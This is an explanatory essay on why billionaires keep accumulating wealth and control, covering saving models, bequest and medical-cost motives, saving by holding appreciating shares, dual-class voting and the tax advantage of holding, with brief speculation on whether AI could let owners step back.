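# Why wealthy people keep accumulating wealth and power, and whether AI could change that

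## Large fortunes and what it would mean to stop

Many people who own far more than they could spend keep working, investing and holding on to the companies that made them rich. Others retire, give the money away or give up power. Economists have mostly treated continued accumulation as a puzzle about saving, asking why people would put aside money that neither they nor their families will ever need. Psychologists and historians have asked about ambition, rank and the love of command. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) may soon let owners leave the work, and perhaps the decisions, to machines. Whether they do will depend on their reasons for continuing.

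The Swiss bank UBS (2026) counted 3,302 billionaires in 2026, 13% more than a year earlier, and put their combined wealth at $19.7 trillion, up from $8.9 trillion in 2017. In March, the business magazine Forbes counted slightly more, 3,428 people with $20.1 trillion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Forbes reveals world’s richest people of 2026. See who made the list* (2026). Neither count can be exact, since many of these people own private companies that have no market price. Manx Radio reported that 20 people on the same Forbes list had more than $100 billion each, up from 15 the year before.

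### How much one would have to spend

In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, the economist Christopher Carroll (2000) calculated how much Bill Gates would have had to spend to stop getting richer. The press then put Gates's fortune at $40 billion. If it earned 10% a year, he would have had to spend $4 billion a year, or over $10 million a day, on things with no resale value, such as meals, travel and services.

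A fortune W that earns a return r grows by r × W in a year, so its owner has to spend r × W a year to keep it from growing. Fortunes have grown a good deal since Carroll wrote. On 1 December 2026, Forbes put Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, at $890 billion, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos at $377 billion, and Larry Ellison of Oracle, who was tenth on the list, at $150 billion (InternetUA, *Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд*, 2026, a Ukrainian summary of the ranking). The table applies half of Carroll's rate of return to these fortunes.

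| Fortune | Return | Growth in a year | Spending per day to stand still |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gates in Carroll's example, $40 billion | 10% | $4 billion | $11 million |
| Musk, $890 billion | 5% | $44.5 billion | $122 million |
| Bezos, $377 billion | 5% | $18.9 billion | $52 million |
| Ellison, $150 billion | 5% | $7.5 billion | $21 million |
| Average billionaire in UBS's count, about $6 billion | 5% | $0.3 billion | $0.8 million |
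| Exactly $1 billion | 5% | $50 million | $137,000 |

A 5% return is a cautious assumption. The total in UBS's count grew by about 9% a year from 2017 to 2026, although part of that growth came from newcomers to the list. The conclusion hardly depends on the rate. At 1% a year, Musk would still have to spend $24 million a day to keep his fortune from growing, more than double the sum in Carroll's example. Musk is 55, and to use up $890 billion by the age of 95, with the remainder earning 5%, he would need to spend about $142 million a day. That is only a sixth more than he would need to spend to keep the fortune level at the same rate. These sums leave out tax, which he would owe as he sold shares to fund the spending and which would use up some of the money.

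Actual returns don't hold steady at 5%. Burleigh (2026), in *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again*, tracked Musk's fortune in the months after SpaceX first sold shares to the public in June. It fell from $1.32 trillion to $957 billion between 16 and 24 June, reached $683.6 billion at the start of August, and rose from $976.9 billion to $1.04 trillion on a single day in October, when SpaceX shares gained nearly 8%. At $122 million a day, Musk would need about eight years to spend the $363 billion he lost in that June fall. Fortunes of this size can shrink quickly, but their owners' spending accounts for almost none of the decline.

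### Wealth, income, consumption and marginal utility

Wealth is what a person owns minus what they owe on a given date. Income is what they receive over a period, such as salary, interest or rent. Most people build wealth from income, so the two are closely related, but for the richest people they are only loosely related. Amazon still pays Bezos a salary of $80,000 a year, according to an April 2026 headline on Fortune's *Billionaires* page. In November 2026, as Amazon's shares rose 8%, his wealth increased by $16 billion, equal to 200,000 years of that salary.

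Consumption is spending on things that people use up, which excludes much of what looks like extravagance. Carroll points out that art, estates, jewelry and even sports teams are nearly all assets, so a billionaire who pays $200 million for a painting has exchanged one form of wealth for another. Insurance, guards and gardeners do count as consumption, but spending $122 million a day on them would be very hard.

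Marginal utility is the extra satisfaction a person gets from one more unit of something, usually a dollar in this context. Economists generally assume that it falls as a person consumes more, since the first dollars buy food and later ones buy a slightly better hotel room. In the standard formula, which Carroll also uses, the marginal utility of consumption c is c<sup>−ρ</sup>, where ρ sets how steeply it falls. Someone who consumes $100 million a year consumes a thousand times as much as someone who consumes $100,000. If ρ = 2, the value in Carroll's worked example, an extra dollar of consumption gives the richer person one millionth as much satisfaction. If ρ = 1, it gives them one thousandth as much, which is still very little. Some rich people have reported much the same from experience. H. L. Hunt, whom Carroll describes as the richest man in the world at the time, thought that anyone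 with $200,000 a year was for practical purposes as well off as he was.

If personal consumption were the only use for money, nearly all of Musk's $890 billion would be worth almost nothing to him, and he would have no reason to work for the next billion. Either the very rich have other uses for money, or continuing to accumulate it requires so little of them that they need hardly any reason to do it.

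One candidate for the "something else" is a project too big for any private fortune to fund. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *What Elon Musk's trillion means in real terms*, calculated that $1 trillion divided among everyone on Earth comes to about $122 each. A trillion dollars is far more than one person could consume, but it would not go far for someone who wanted to change how the whole world lives or to settle another planet.

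### Why the money comes with the company

Most founders' fortunes consist mainly of shares in their companies, with little cash. A founder begins by owning all or most of a company that is worth little. Investors later buy part of it at a higher price, and everyone then values the founder's remaining shares at that price. Most of the fortune has therefore never passed through the founder's bank account. When Musk's fortune stood at $1.04 trillion in October, Burleigh put his stake in Tesla at $156.6 billion, his tunnelling business, The Boring Company, at $13.1 billion and the brain-implant company Neuralink at $3.42 billion. Most of the remainder, which was well over $800 billion, was SpaceX. Ellison and the computer maker Michael Dell each own 40% of the companies they founded.

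A share carries a claim on the company's money and, usually, a vote on who runs it. An owner who sells shares or gives them to charity also gives up the votes. Carroll quotes the nineteenth-century railroad owner Cornelius Vanderbilt as saying, "If you give away the surplus [money], you give away the control." That is true at a company with one vote per share. Someone who owns 40% and gives away half keeps 20% of the votes, and other shareholders can combine to outvote them much more easily.

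Many founders now keep control through shares with extra votes. At SpaceX, each Class A share has one vote and each Class B share has ten, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Class B holders also elect a majority of the board by themselves. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the sale. Fortune (2026) reported that a group of investors who objected to the plan put his votes at 79% and his equity at only 42%. The investors also pointed out that only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman and that he controls those shares, so he cannot be removed from either job without his consent.

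Ten-vote shares considerably weaken Vanderbilt's link between wealth and control. Suppose a founder holds a fraction x of all shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote each. The founder casts 10x votes for every 1 − x that the others cast, and so wins whenever 10x is greater than 1 − x, or x is above one eleventh (about 9%). A founder who starts with 42% could give away more than three quarters of that stake and still outvote all the other shareholders combined. If that founder keeps the whole fortune, the need to hold on to control can't be the only reason.

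### Four things "stopping" can mean

People ask why the rich don't stop as if stopping were one act. It can be any of four, and a person can do each without the others:

- Ceasing to work. Warren Buffett has passed the job of chief executive of Berkshire Hathaway, his investment company, to Greg Abel, and at 96 he is still seventh on the Forbes list with $158 billion.
- Ceasing to add to wealth. A chief executive can keep the job, the existing shares and the votes while spending the whole of their salary and turning down any new grant of shares.
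- Giving wealth away. A founder with ten-vote shares can hand three quarters of a fortune to charity and turn up at the office the next day as the person nobody can dismiss.
- Giving up control. The same founder can swap ten-vote shares for one-vote shares, one for one, and keep the job and every dollar.

Andrew Carnegie, the steel magnate, could be described as a man who couldn't stop or as one who did, depending on which kind of stopping is meant. As a young man he promised himself that he would retire once he reached a certain level of wealth, but according to a historian whom Carroll cites, he kept going. He also gave away more than 90% of his fortune before he died.

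Ceasing to add to wealth is the hardest of the four to define. In the weak sense it means putting in nothing new, which anybody can do. But the shares already there may keep rising in price (a capital gain), and then the fortune still grows. In the strong sense the fortune itself must stop growing. As the table above shows, the owner can't achieve this through consumption and has to give away very large sums. In April 2026 the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott gave $70 million to the charity Meals on Wheels America, Fortune reported. A gift of that size would offset about 14 hours of a 5% annual return on Musk's fortune.

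Giving on that scale would not necessarily lower the giver's place in the ranking. Burleigh calculated that in October Musk could have given $89.40 to every person on Earth, about $742 billion in total, and still been the richest of them, about $1 billion ahead of Google co-founder Larry Page. He could not have done this in practice, because a share's price reflects the few shares that trade on a given day, and trying to sell hundreds of billions of dollars' worth would push the price down long before they were all sold.

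### Motive, default and selection

Explanations of why people carry on come in three kinds, which can all be true of the same person.

A motive is something a person wants and gets by continuing to accumulate wealth. Carroll considers the usual suggestions: love of money for itself, pride in doing a job well, status, power, and plans for philanthropy. He argues that which one is right makes almost no difference to a model of saving, because each leads a person to keep accumulating. His preferred model, the "capitalist spirit" model, assumes that people get satisfaction directly from wealth.

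That is reasonable for predicting how much people save, but not for predicting how they will treat a machine that can take over their work. Somebody who wants to see a disease cured ought to welcome an AI system that runs the foundation better than they do. Somebody who enjoys the work may keep doing it even when the machine is better at it, much as people still play chess. Somebody who wants command will probably let the machine decide while keeping the power to overrule it, and will hold on to the votes.

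Rich people's own accounts of their motives help only a little. UBS surveyed 111 of its billionaire clients, and nearly three quarters planned to put more money over the next 15 years into "moonshots", ambitious ventures with very uncertain outcomes. The reasons they cited most were long-term value, breakthrough innovation, lasting impact for future generations, and solving social or environmental problems. Being able to buy more was not among them, which fits the arithmetic. But UBS asked about one type of investment, not about why its clients keep accumulating wealth, and they may have given answers that made them look good to their bank.

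Conduct may be a better guide to motive. Musk has said that saving for retirement is irrelevant because AI will create a world of abundance, according to Fortune. Bloomberg Tax's *SpaceX Filing Reveals $4.28 Billion Loss, Musk's Tight Grip* (2026) reported on a May 2026 disclosure that SpaceX would give him as many as 1 billion more shares if he met goals that include a settlement on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. His remark is consistent with the pay plan if he wants the shares for the votes, for Mars or for his place in the wealth ranking, but not if he wants them to pay for his old age. The plan doesn't show which of the first three motives he has.

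If the owner of a large fortune decides nothing, the shares stay where they are and rise or fall, whereas giving away $40 billion a year takes a decision, a staff and a long list of recipients. On this account, a fortune can keep growing for decades even if its owner doesn't much care about it. AI that manages money and companies well would make holding on to a fortune even less trouble, so such fortunes would probably go on growing, whether or not their owners are greedy.

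Selection makes the people on rich lists look more driven than the rich as a whole. The lists include only people who still have their money, and someone who gives away nine tenths of a fortune, as Carnegie did, drops down the list or off it. The same selection would apply to AI. Even if most wealthy owners were content to let AI systems make their decisions, those who refused would make up a growing share of the people still making decisions.

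## Why people save more than they or their heirs could spend

In the life-cycle model, the standard economic theory of saving, people save to pay for their own later spending. They build up wealth while they are earning, live on it after they retire and, if they could time it perfectly, would spend the last dollar on the day they died. With modest adjustments, the theory fits the typical household well, but not a billionaire who is still accumulating wealth at 80. Economists have suggested that such people may be saving for their heirs, or may value having the wealth whether or not anybody ever spends it.

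### Saving for one's own old age

Carroll tested the life-cycle model on the rich using a version by Hubbard, Skinner and Zeldes, in which households can't foresee their incomes or how long they will live. He compared the simulated households with real ones from the 1983, 1989, 1992 and 1995 rounds of the Survey of Consumer Finances, a US survey that deliberately includes many rich people. The simulated average came close to the real one, but only because two errors cancelled out. The middle household in the simulation had more wealth relative to its income than the middle household in the survey, while the household at the 99th percentile had far less than its real counterpart.

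In Carroll's simulations, greater patience did not fully explain why the rich save so much. Hubbard, Skinner and Zeldes had assumed that people discount the future by 3% a year, so that a pleasure a year away counts about 3% less than the same pleasure today. When Carroll cut that rate to zero, his simulated savers cared as much about being comfortable at 85 as at 45. They saved more, but their wealth stayed far below that of the real top 1%. Other plausible changes to the settings also fell short. Even a perfectly patient person has only one lifetime to pay for, which limits how much they would want to save.

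Carroll also looked at annuities, which pay an income for as long as the buyer lives and nothing afterwards. They are ideal for someone who cares only about their own consumption, because the buyer can't outlive the money and leaves none of it behind. To compare pensions with other wealth, he calculated what a dollar a year for life is worth at a given age, multiplying each future dollar by the chance that the person would be alive to receive it and discounting it at 3% a year. On this measure, the average household over 65 held about 55% of its wealth as annuities, while the richest 1% held only 10% of theirs that way.

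That gap is weaker evidence than it looks. It includes the value of people's homes in annuity wealth, which raises the figure for ordinary households because a home is often the largest thing they own. The biggest annuity in the data is Social Security, the US state pension, which people don't buy. *Why Do Retired Households Draw Down Their Wealth So Slowly?* (French, Jones and McGee, 2023) points out that Americans in general buy few annuities. Buyers tend to expect long lives, which pushes up the price, and retirees who may soon face a large medical bill want cash at hand. Carroll himself raised similar doubts and called the evidence suggestive.

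How wealth changes in old age is a better test, because life-cycle savers should run down their wealth as they age even if nobody can buy an annuity. By about 80, the simulated savers were doing so fairly fast. In the surveys, the wealth of the top 1% grew more slowly or stopped growing at around 65, but it did not noticeably fall after that. However, each round of the survey covered a new cross-section of households, and rich people live longer than poor ones. The very old people in the sample are therefore richer than their generation was as a whole, which can hide some of the running down. French and colleagues conclude that, however researchers correct for this bias, retired households draw down their wealth too slowly to fit the simple life-cycle model.

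### Saving for heirs

Later generations could spend a fortune that is too large for one person to spend. In the dynastic model, which the economist Robert Barro proposed in 1974, each generation cares about the well-being of the next, so the family behaves like one person who lives forever. Some fortunes seem to fit this model. Carroll found that the 400 richest households in America in 1995 included at least 11 with descendants of Pierre du Pont, who died in 1817.

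However, the model has the awkward implication that parents who care about their children's well-being would leave more to the poorer ones, and that people without children would leave nothing. In one study that Carroll cites, parents with several children split the estate roughly equally about 80% of the time.

The rich seldom mention heirs when asked why they save. The 1992 survey asked people for their five most important reasons. Of 652 households in the richest 1%, 2% put leaving an inheritance first and 4% included it among the five. The figures for the whole sample were nearly the same, at 3% and 5%. In a focus group held to prepare the 1995 survey, eight wealthy people discussed saving for three hours, and none gave leaving a bequest as a reason. A group of eight is very weak evidence, as Carroll says. Even the larger survey records only what people were willing or able to say about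 themselves.

Wealthy elderly people without children seem at least as reluctant to spend down their wealth as those with children. In the 1992 and 1995 surveys, 23% of those with children said they had spent more than their income that year, and 5% said they usually did. Essentially none of those without children said either, although some of the parents' "spending" may have been gifts to their children. This comparison relies on what a small number of people said about their own budgets. Only about a tenth of elderly couples were childless, and so few of those were rich that Carroll couldn't estimate how their wealth changed with age, even after pooling all four surveys. Tax records on people who died in 1982 and owed estate tax show that those without children left almost exactly as much, on average, as those with children.

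Newer studies with larger samples have mostly also found that having children makes little difference to how much people save, at least among people of ordinary wealth. De Nardi, French and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Couples and Singles Save during Retirement?*, found only small and statistically insignificant differences in wealth growth between retired Americans with and without children, using data from 1996 to 2014.

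Rich people still care who gets their money. In *How large are bequest motives?*, Kværner followed 700,000 people who had bad news about their health. The news made them more likely to pass wealth to the next generation and increased the amounts, and wealthier parents passed on more. In *Bequest and Tax Planning*, Kopczuk studied Americans rich enough to owe estate tax. When the final illness had lasted months or years, the estates on their tax returns were 15% to 20% smaller. He argues that medical bills and lost income can't explain the drop, and that these people rearranged their affairs on their deathbeds to reduce the tax. They cared enough about their heirs to do this, but many had put it off until they were dying, and Kopczuk concludes that their wish to keep hold of their wealth while alive was stronger. His later review of the research, *Taxation of Intergenerational Transfers and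 Wealth* (2012), found mixed motives that differ from person to person, and again stressed how much people value control over their wealth.

### How far up medical costs can explain saving

Old people may also hold on to money because they're afraid of what the end of life will cost. A long stay in a nursing home can ruin an American family, and Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, pays for only part of it. On this account, a life-cycle model with a more realistic picture of risk can explain slow spending without assuming a love of money.

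De Nardi and colleagues built a model that includes those risks and fitted it to data on 4,634 retired households. They then removed one reason for saving at a time to see how much wealth the simulated households would still hold. The table shows their results at different points in the wealth distribution, in 2014 dollars.

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
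| Wealth with all motives | $50,300 | $149,300 | $387,800 | $360,800 |
| Without medical costs | −60.0% | −21.1% | −0.4% | −3.1% |
| Without any wish to leave bequests | +7.5% | +7.4% | −7.5% | −14.8% |
| Without either | −62.5% | −45.4% | −42.3% | −42.5% |

Medical costs explain most of the saving near the bottom and, taken alone, almost none at the 75th percentile. The bottom row complicates that. Taking away both motives cuts wealth at the 75th percentile by 42%, far more than the two separate cuts added together. The same $300,000 can pay for a nursing home if its owner needs one and go to the children if not, so removing one purpose leaves the other as a reason to keep it. (Poorer households end up with more when nobody wants to leave bequests because widows and widowers then keep money that would have gone to other heirs at the first death.)

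This account explains a lot about people with a few hundred thousand dollars, and probably something about people with a few million, but it can't explain the very rich. De Nardi and colleagues fitted their model to wealth at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and checked it at the 90th, so their tests stop well short of the top 1%. Medical costs are also far too small to explain the largest fortunes. Among single people in the top third by income, out-of-pocket medical spending rises to about $18,000 a year at the oldest ages. Even a billionaire who set aside $10 million a year for 30 years, to cover experimental treatments and round-the-clock nurses, would need only $300 million. That is less than a third of a $1 billion fortune and about 0.03% of Musk's.

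In these estimates, the wish to leave bequests grows with wealth, so it can help explain saving by richer people. The estimates imply that a single person who knew they would die within the year would leave nothing if they had less than $29,600, but would leave more than three quarters of their wealth if they had $100,000. But the model's "bequest motive" is only satisfaction from wealth left over at death, whoever receives it. *Saving after Retirement and Preferences for Residual Wealth*, a Bank of Canada paper on Norwegian households, estimated strong motives of this kind in people both with and without children. It tentatively interprets this as a sign that people value leftover wealth for some reason besides love for their children.

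### Wealth as an end in itself

John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1919 that the rich of the pre-war years claimed to be saving for old age or for their children, but that their savings were "never to be consumed", by them or by their heirs. Michau, Ono and Schlegl quote the passage in *The Preference for Wealth and Inequality* (2023).

The sociologist Max Weber described the same attitude in 1905 as the spirit of capitalism, a sense of duty to increase one's capital as an end in itself. He thought it "absolutely irrational" from the standpoint of a person's own happiness. *Wealth and the Capitalist Spirit* (Francis, 2008) traces how economists modelled this attitude mathematically. In 1994 Heng-Fu Zou assumed that people get satisfaction directly from wealth as well as from consumption. Under this assumption, they behave as if they were more patient, which speeds up economic growth. Two years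 later Gurdip Bakshi and Zhiwu Chen used a similar assumption, with wealth as a mark of social standing, to study share prices. Zou's *The spirit of capitalism and savings behavior* treats saving for old age and saving for bequests as special cases of the same model.

Carroll added a simple formula that treats wealth as a luxury, something people want more of, relative to other things, as they get richer. A person has lifetime resources w, consumes c and keeps the rest, w − c. Consumption gives satisfaction c<sup>1−ρ</sup>/(1 − ρ), the standard form, and kept wealth gives (w − c + γ)<sup>1−α</sup>/(1 − α). As before, ρ sets how quickly the pleasure of consuming fades, and α does the same for owning. The constant γ keeps the value of the first dollar of kept wealth finite, so poor people do best by spending everything they have.

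The person does best by consuming until the last dollar consumed gives exactly as much satisfaction as the last dollar kept. With ρ = 2, α = 1 and γ = 1, that means 1/c² = 1/(w − c + 1), or c² + c = w + 1. Solving for c gives

c = (−1 + √(1 + 4(1 + w)))/2

for anyone with w above 1. People with less than that consume everything, just as in the life-cycle model.

| Lifetime resources w | Consumed | Kept | Share kept | Share of the next dollar consumed |
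| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 33% |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 60% | 20% |
| 11 | 3 | 8 | 73% | 14% |
| 109 | 10 | 99 | 91% | 5% |

The units are arbitrary. If 1 stands for $5 million over a lifetime, the person in the last row has $545 million and consumes $50 million of it. That person has 109 times as much money as the person in the first row, consumes ten times as much, and would spend only five cents of the next dollar. As w grows without limit, the share kept approaches 100%. Carroll says the main results still hold when he extends the model to many periods and adds income from work and investments.

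The model doesn't require the rich to be extraordinarily greedy. Suppose somebody cares about owning wealth only a hundredth as much as the formula assumes. They start keeping some of it at w = 10 instead of w = 1, and by w = 10,000 they still keep 90%. This happens because the pleasure of owning fades more slowly than the pleasure of consuming. If both faded at the same rate, with ρ and α both equal to 2, this person would never keep more than about 9%, however rich they became. Carroll gives the example of yachts and companies. If owning another one has even a modest appeal, that appeal will eventually exceed the pleasure of spending another dollar on meals and travel. He adds that extreme greed does exist too.

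### Is the explanation circular?

The economist Joan Robinson complained in 1962 that utility maximization was a concept of "impregnable circularity". Whatever people do, an economist can say they did it because it gave them more satisfaction than the alternatives, and can write a formula to match. By the same reasoning, people who keep wealth they will never use must like keeping it, but this doesn't explain why they do.

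Carroll raises this objection against his own model and agrees that a utility function needs some support besides the facts it was built to fit. He cites what rich people and their observers have said. Several tycoons described part of their wealth as surplus, or talked about money as a way of keeping score or as a source of power. These remarks help his case only a little, because the rich people who get quoted aren't a random sample, and with enough of them one could find a remark to fit almost any motive.

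A better defense of the formula is that it can be tested. It implies that the more resources people have, the larger the share they keep, even among the very richest. Consistent with this, Llanes, Thompson and Volz (2025), in *Do the Rich Really Save More?*, found in recent US data that the highest lifetime earners had accumulated the most relative to their earnings, even without unrealized capital gains. The formula also implies that taxes on bequests should hardly change how much the very rich consume. Carroll considers a rise in the tax from 40% to 80%. With his numbers, the level of resources at which people begin to leave bequests rises from about 1.3 to 2.2, so some moderately rich people would decide to spend everything, but somebody with w = 109 would raise their consumption by less than 2%. If billionaires spent much more after such a tax rise, that would be evidence against this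 version of the model.

Economists have also checked whether the assumption can produce a realistic distribution of wealth. Francis added it to a simple life-cycle model, changed nothing else, and got wealth about as unequal as it is in the United States, although she thought the model still needed work on the top percentiles. Michau and colleagues matched the concentration at the top while assuming that only a fifth of families have any taste for wealth, and that a family keeps that taste for three generations on average. But rival models can match the distribution too, so a good fit doesn't show that the capitalist spirit model is right. Michau and colleagues list several that let patience vary from family to family, or let some investors be luckier than others. Carroll's model of patient savers fell short, but its savers planned for a single lifetime, and dynasties can plan for longer.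 The capitalist spirit model is probably the simplest explanation that also covers people without children.

### Different motives, the same saving

Even if the model is right, it doesn't explain what rich people want from their wealth. Its term for wealth covers anything that money provides when it isn't spent on consumption. Carroll admits that the motives he considers, from love of money to planned philanthropy, are "essentially indistinguishable" in their effect on saving. A miser and a philanthropist who plans to give everything away at death would save in the same way, and only their wills would show the difference. Each motive is a reason to keep the next dollar, because a dollar spent on dinner can't raise anyone's rank, buy a company or endow a university.

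Researchers who study ordinary retirees also have trouble separating motives for saving, even with only two or three to consider. French and colleagues call this the "fundamental identification problem" of their field. Models with and without a wish to leave bequests fit the data on wealth almost equally well, so economists have turned to choices that the motives would affect differently. In one survey, researchers asked people to divide an imaginary $100,000 between two locked boxes, one that would pay only for their own long-term care and one that would go only to their heirs. They found caution about the cost of care to be at least as strong as the wish to leave bequests. Studies of who buys annuities and care insurance tend to find a larger role for bequests. Economists still haven't settled the balance between the two motives, despite decades of work with far better data than anyone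 has about billionaires.

Some real situations can help separate billionaires' possible motives for saving. A tax that took the same fraction of every large fortune would leave their ranking unchanged, so a person who cared only about rank would lose nothing, while one saving to endow a university could endow only a smaller one. Carroll notes in passing that status and a direct love of wealth might call for different tax policies, even though they produce the same saving. A founder whose shares carry ten votes each would give up little by donating most of the fortune if they wanted only control, but a great deal if they loved the money. And a person accumulating wealth for philanthropy has to decide every year whether to start giving now.

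## How fortunes grow when nobody decides to add to them

People who own shares can get richer when the price rises and they don't sell, whether they are misers, philanthropists or people who never think about money. They don't have to put aside any income, and an economist who saw only their pay and spending might conclude that they had saved nothing all year.

Economists measure saving in two ways. Net saving is the income a person doesn't spend, excluding capital gains, and the net saving rate divides it by ordinary income. Gross saving is the total change in the person's wealth, including gains, and the gross saving rate divides it by income plus gains. The two rates are the same for someone with no assets, but they can differ widely for a rich person.

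### Saving by holding

*Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution* (Fagereng, Holm and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people who each earn $100,000 and save a tenth of it. One owns no assets. The other owns $1 million of assets, which rise in price by 2%, or $20,000. Including that gain, the owner has an income of $120,000 and saves $30,000 of it. The owner's gross saving rate is therefore 25%, against 10% for the person without assets, even though both spend $90,000.

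In general, if s is the net saving rate, g the rate of capital gains and a the ratio of assets to income, the gross saving rate is (s + ga)/(1 + ga). As a grows, s has less effect on the gross saving rate. The table uses the income, net saving rate and 2% gain from the example and varies only the assets.

| Assets | Capital gain | Net saving rate | Gross saving rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | 10% | 10% |
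| $1 million | $20,000 | 10% | 25% |
| $10 million | $200,000 | 10% | 70% |
| $100 million | $2 million | 10% | 96% |
| $1 billion | $20 million | 10% | 99.6% |

A founder's salary can be less than $100,000 a year, though few billionaires live on so little. Suppose Bezos sold $100 million of shares every year and spent all of it. That would be 1,250 times his $80,000 salary from Amazon. With a 5% return, his $377 billion fortune would still grow by almost $19 billion in the first year.

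Norway taxes wealth, so it keeps records of what every household owns. Fagereng and colleagues used 33 million yearly observations from 2006 to 2015 to study how saving varies with wealth. The typical net saving rate, which excludes capital gains, was about 7% nearly everywhere from the 25th percentile of wealth to the 99th. The gross rate, which counts capital gains as both income and saving, rose with wealth and reached about 50% in the top 1%. For a household that saves 7% of its income excluding capital gains, a gross rate of 50% implies gains worth about 86% of that income. Fagereng and colleagues use the term "saving by holding" for keeping assets as they rise in value.

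Prices fell for much of the population in 2008 and 2009, but the net saving rate stayed about as flat as in other years. Households neither sold in good years to spend their gains nor bought more in bad years to make up their losses. We might expect someone determined to get richer every year to save more after a loss.

Holding doesn't have to be laziness, either. Fagereng and colleagues show that it can be the best plan for people who care only about consumption. Imagine someone with a wage w and k shares that each pay a dividend D, where wages, dividends and share prices all grow at the rate g. Let r be the total return on the shares, δ the rate at which the person discounts the future, and ρ, as before, how steeply the marginal utility of consumption falls. The best level of consumption is

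c = (r − (r − δ)/ρ) × (w + Dk)/(r − g).

If r equals δ + ρg, the first bracket becomes r − g and cancels, leaving c = w + Dk. This person spends their entire income, never sells a share, and sees their wealth grow at the rate g forever. They keep the shares for next year's dividends, not because they value wealth itself, so their fortune grows without their aiming for it.

The people in this model live forever, so it suits a dynasty better than a single person, who would want to sell before dying. The flat net saving rate is also consistent with the capitalist spirit model. If income from assets grows faster than wages, the rich have a reason to save less, which could offset a taste for wealth that makes them save more. The Norwegian results show only that people don't need such a taste to hold on to their assets.

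A fortune grows on its own only if it includes something that appreciates. Brendler and Kuhn (2025) found that most of the wealth gap between high-income and low-income Americans came from whether they owned any assets such as homes, retirement accounts and businesses. How much they put into each mattered less.

### Do rich Americans save more?

US studies mostly find that the rich save a larger share of their income, even when capital gains aren't counted. The standard reference, *Do the Rich Save More?* (Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes, 2004), used a survey of the same households in 1983 and 1989. With capital gains included, the typical saving rate was 1% in the bottom fifth by income, 24% in the top fifth, 37% in the top 5% and 51% in the top 1%. The top 1% figure comes from about a hundred households, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

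Milton Friedman warned in the 1950s that comparing households' saving by their current income is misleading, because people save more in an unusually good year. Dynan and colleagues therefore also sorted households by signs of their long-run income, such as education, the value of their cars and their earnings in other years. Saving still rose with income. In a second survey, they separated out most capital gains, which added only five or six percentage points to the saving rate of the top fifth.

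Llanes and colleagues at the Federal Reserve compared the wealth of Americans aged 48 to 62 with everything they had earned in their working lives. They counted pensions and Social Security as wealth, which greatly raises the figures for poorer households. The top tenth still stood out, whether or not unrealized gains were counted.

| | Fagereng and colleagues | Llanes and colleagues | Dynan and colleagues |
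| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place and time | Norway, 2006–2015 | US, 2022 | US, 1980s |
| Households ranked by | Wealth | Lifetime earnings | Income |
| What they measure | Saving in a year, as a share of income | Wealth, as a multiple of lifetime earnings | Saving over several years, as a share of income |
| With capital gains | About 50% in the top 1% | 1.01 in the top 2%, 0.45 in the ninth tenth | 51% in the top 1%, 24% in the top fifth |
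| Without capital gains | About 7% across most of the distribution | About 0.70 in the top 2%, 0.36 in the ninth tenth | 14% in the top fifth, 1% in the bottom fifth |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies rank people. When Fagereng and colleagues rank Norwegians by income, net saving also rises steeply. Many of the wealthiest people are retirees or heirs with little reason to save more, while the highest earners are mostly at the height of their careers. Llanes and colleagues argue that ranking people by wealth shows what they do once they are rich, while their own ranking shows how people behave while they are getting rich.

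In their data, the typical household in the top 2% by lifetime earnings had a net worth of 0.93 times its lifetime earnings, or 0.63 times without capital gains, so gains made up about a third of its wealth. For the top 2% by net worth, the ratio fell from 2.3 to 1.1 without gains, so gains made up about half. Some of that difference arises because people whose shares happened to soar end up near the top of a wealth ranking. But the ranking by wealth is more relevant here, because the question is why people who are already rich keep accumulating.

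The ratio in the US study isn't quite a saving rate either, because reinvested dividends add to wealth but don't count as lifetime earnings. Some of what remains after Llanes and colleagues take out capital gains is therefore also money that came from owning assets, and people whose dividends are reinvested automatically gained it without making a new decision.

The rich also hold different assets in the two countries. Housing makes up 45% of the net worth of the top 1% in Norway but only 23% in the United States, while stocks make up 2% in Norway and 32% in the United States. People live in their houses and moving is expensive, so a Norwegian who keeps a house that has risen in value isn't much like a founder who keeps shares that have. Fagereng and colleagues looked separately at households with at least a quarter of their financial wealth in stocks. Leaving out the crisis years, the net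 saving rate of these households rose gently with wealth instead of staying flat, from about 2% among the least wealthy to 8% just below the top.

### Why the studies stop short of billionaires

Norway's top 1% started at just under $2 million. In the US study, the median net worth of the top 2% of earners was $9.1 million. A person with $1 billion has about 110 times that.

The Norwegian measurements also become unreliable at the very top, where they would be most useful. The results depend on whether the profit a company keeps counts as saving by its owners. If it always counts, the average net saving rate in the top 1% is 20%. If it counts only for unlisted companies that people own directly, the rate is minus 10%. A founder like Bezos could look thrifty or extravagant depending on that choice, without changing how he lives. The data also miss most of the capital gains on private companies,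 because the tax office records those companies at close to their book value.

The 7% saving rate can't hold for the very richest. Suppose someone's $100 billion stake earns profits of $3 billion a year, and these count as the owner's income. An owner who saved only 7% of that income would spend about $7.6 million a day. Hardly anyone can consume that much, so billionaires must save a far larger share of such income, whatever their motives.

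In *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?*, Hubmer, Halvorsen and colleagues compared the richest 0.1% of Norwegian households aged 45 to 64 with the median household. Higher saving rates accounted for 36% of the difference in wealth, inheritances for 31%, higher returns for 28% and labor income for 5%. A quarter of the richest households had started with debts larger than their assets. They had to build their fortunes through high pay, very high saving and very high returns before those fortunes could grow just by being held.

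### What rewards holding over selling

The United States, like most countries, generally taxes a capital gain only when the owner sells. Suppose a founder has $10 billion of shares that cost almost nothing, the tax on gains is 20%, and investments return 5% a year. If the founder sells now, pays the tax and reinvests the remaining $8 billion, they will have $29.3 billion after tax in 30 years. If they keep the original shares and sell them in 30 years, they will have $34.6 billion after tax. The $5.3 billion difference comes entirely from paying the tax later.

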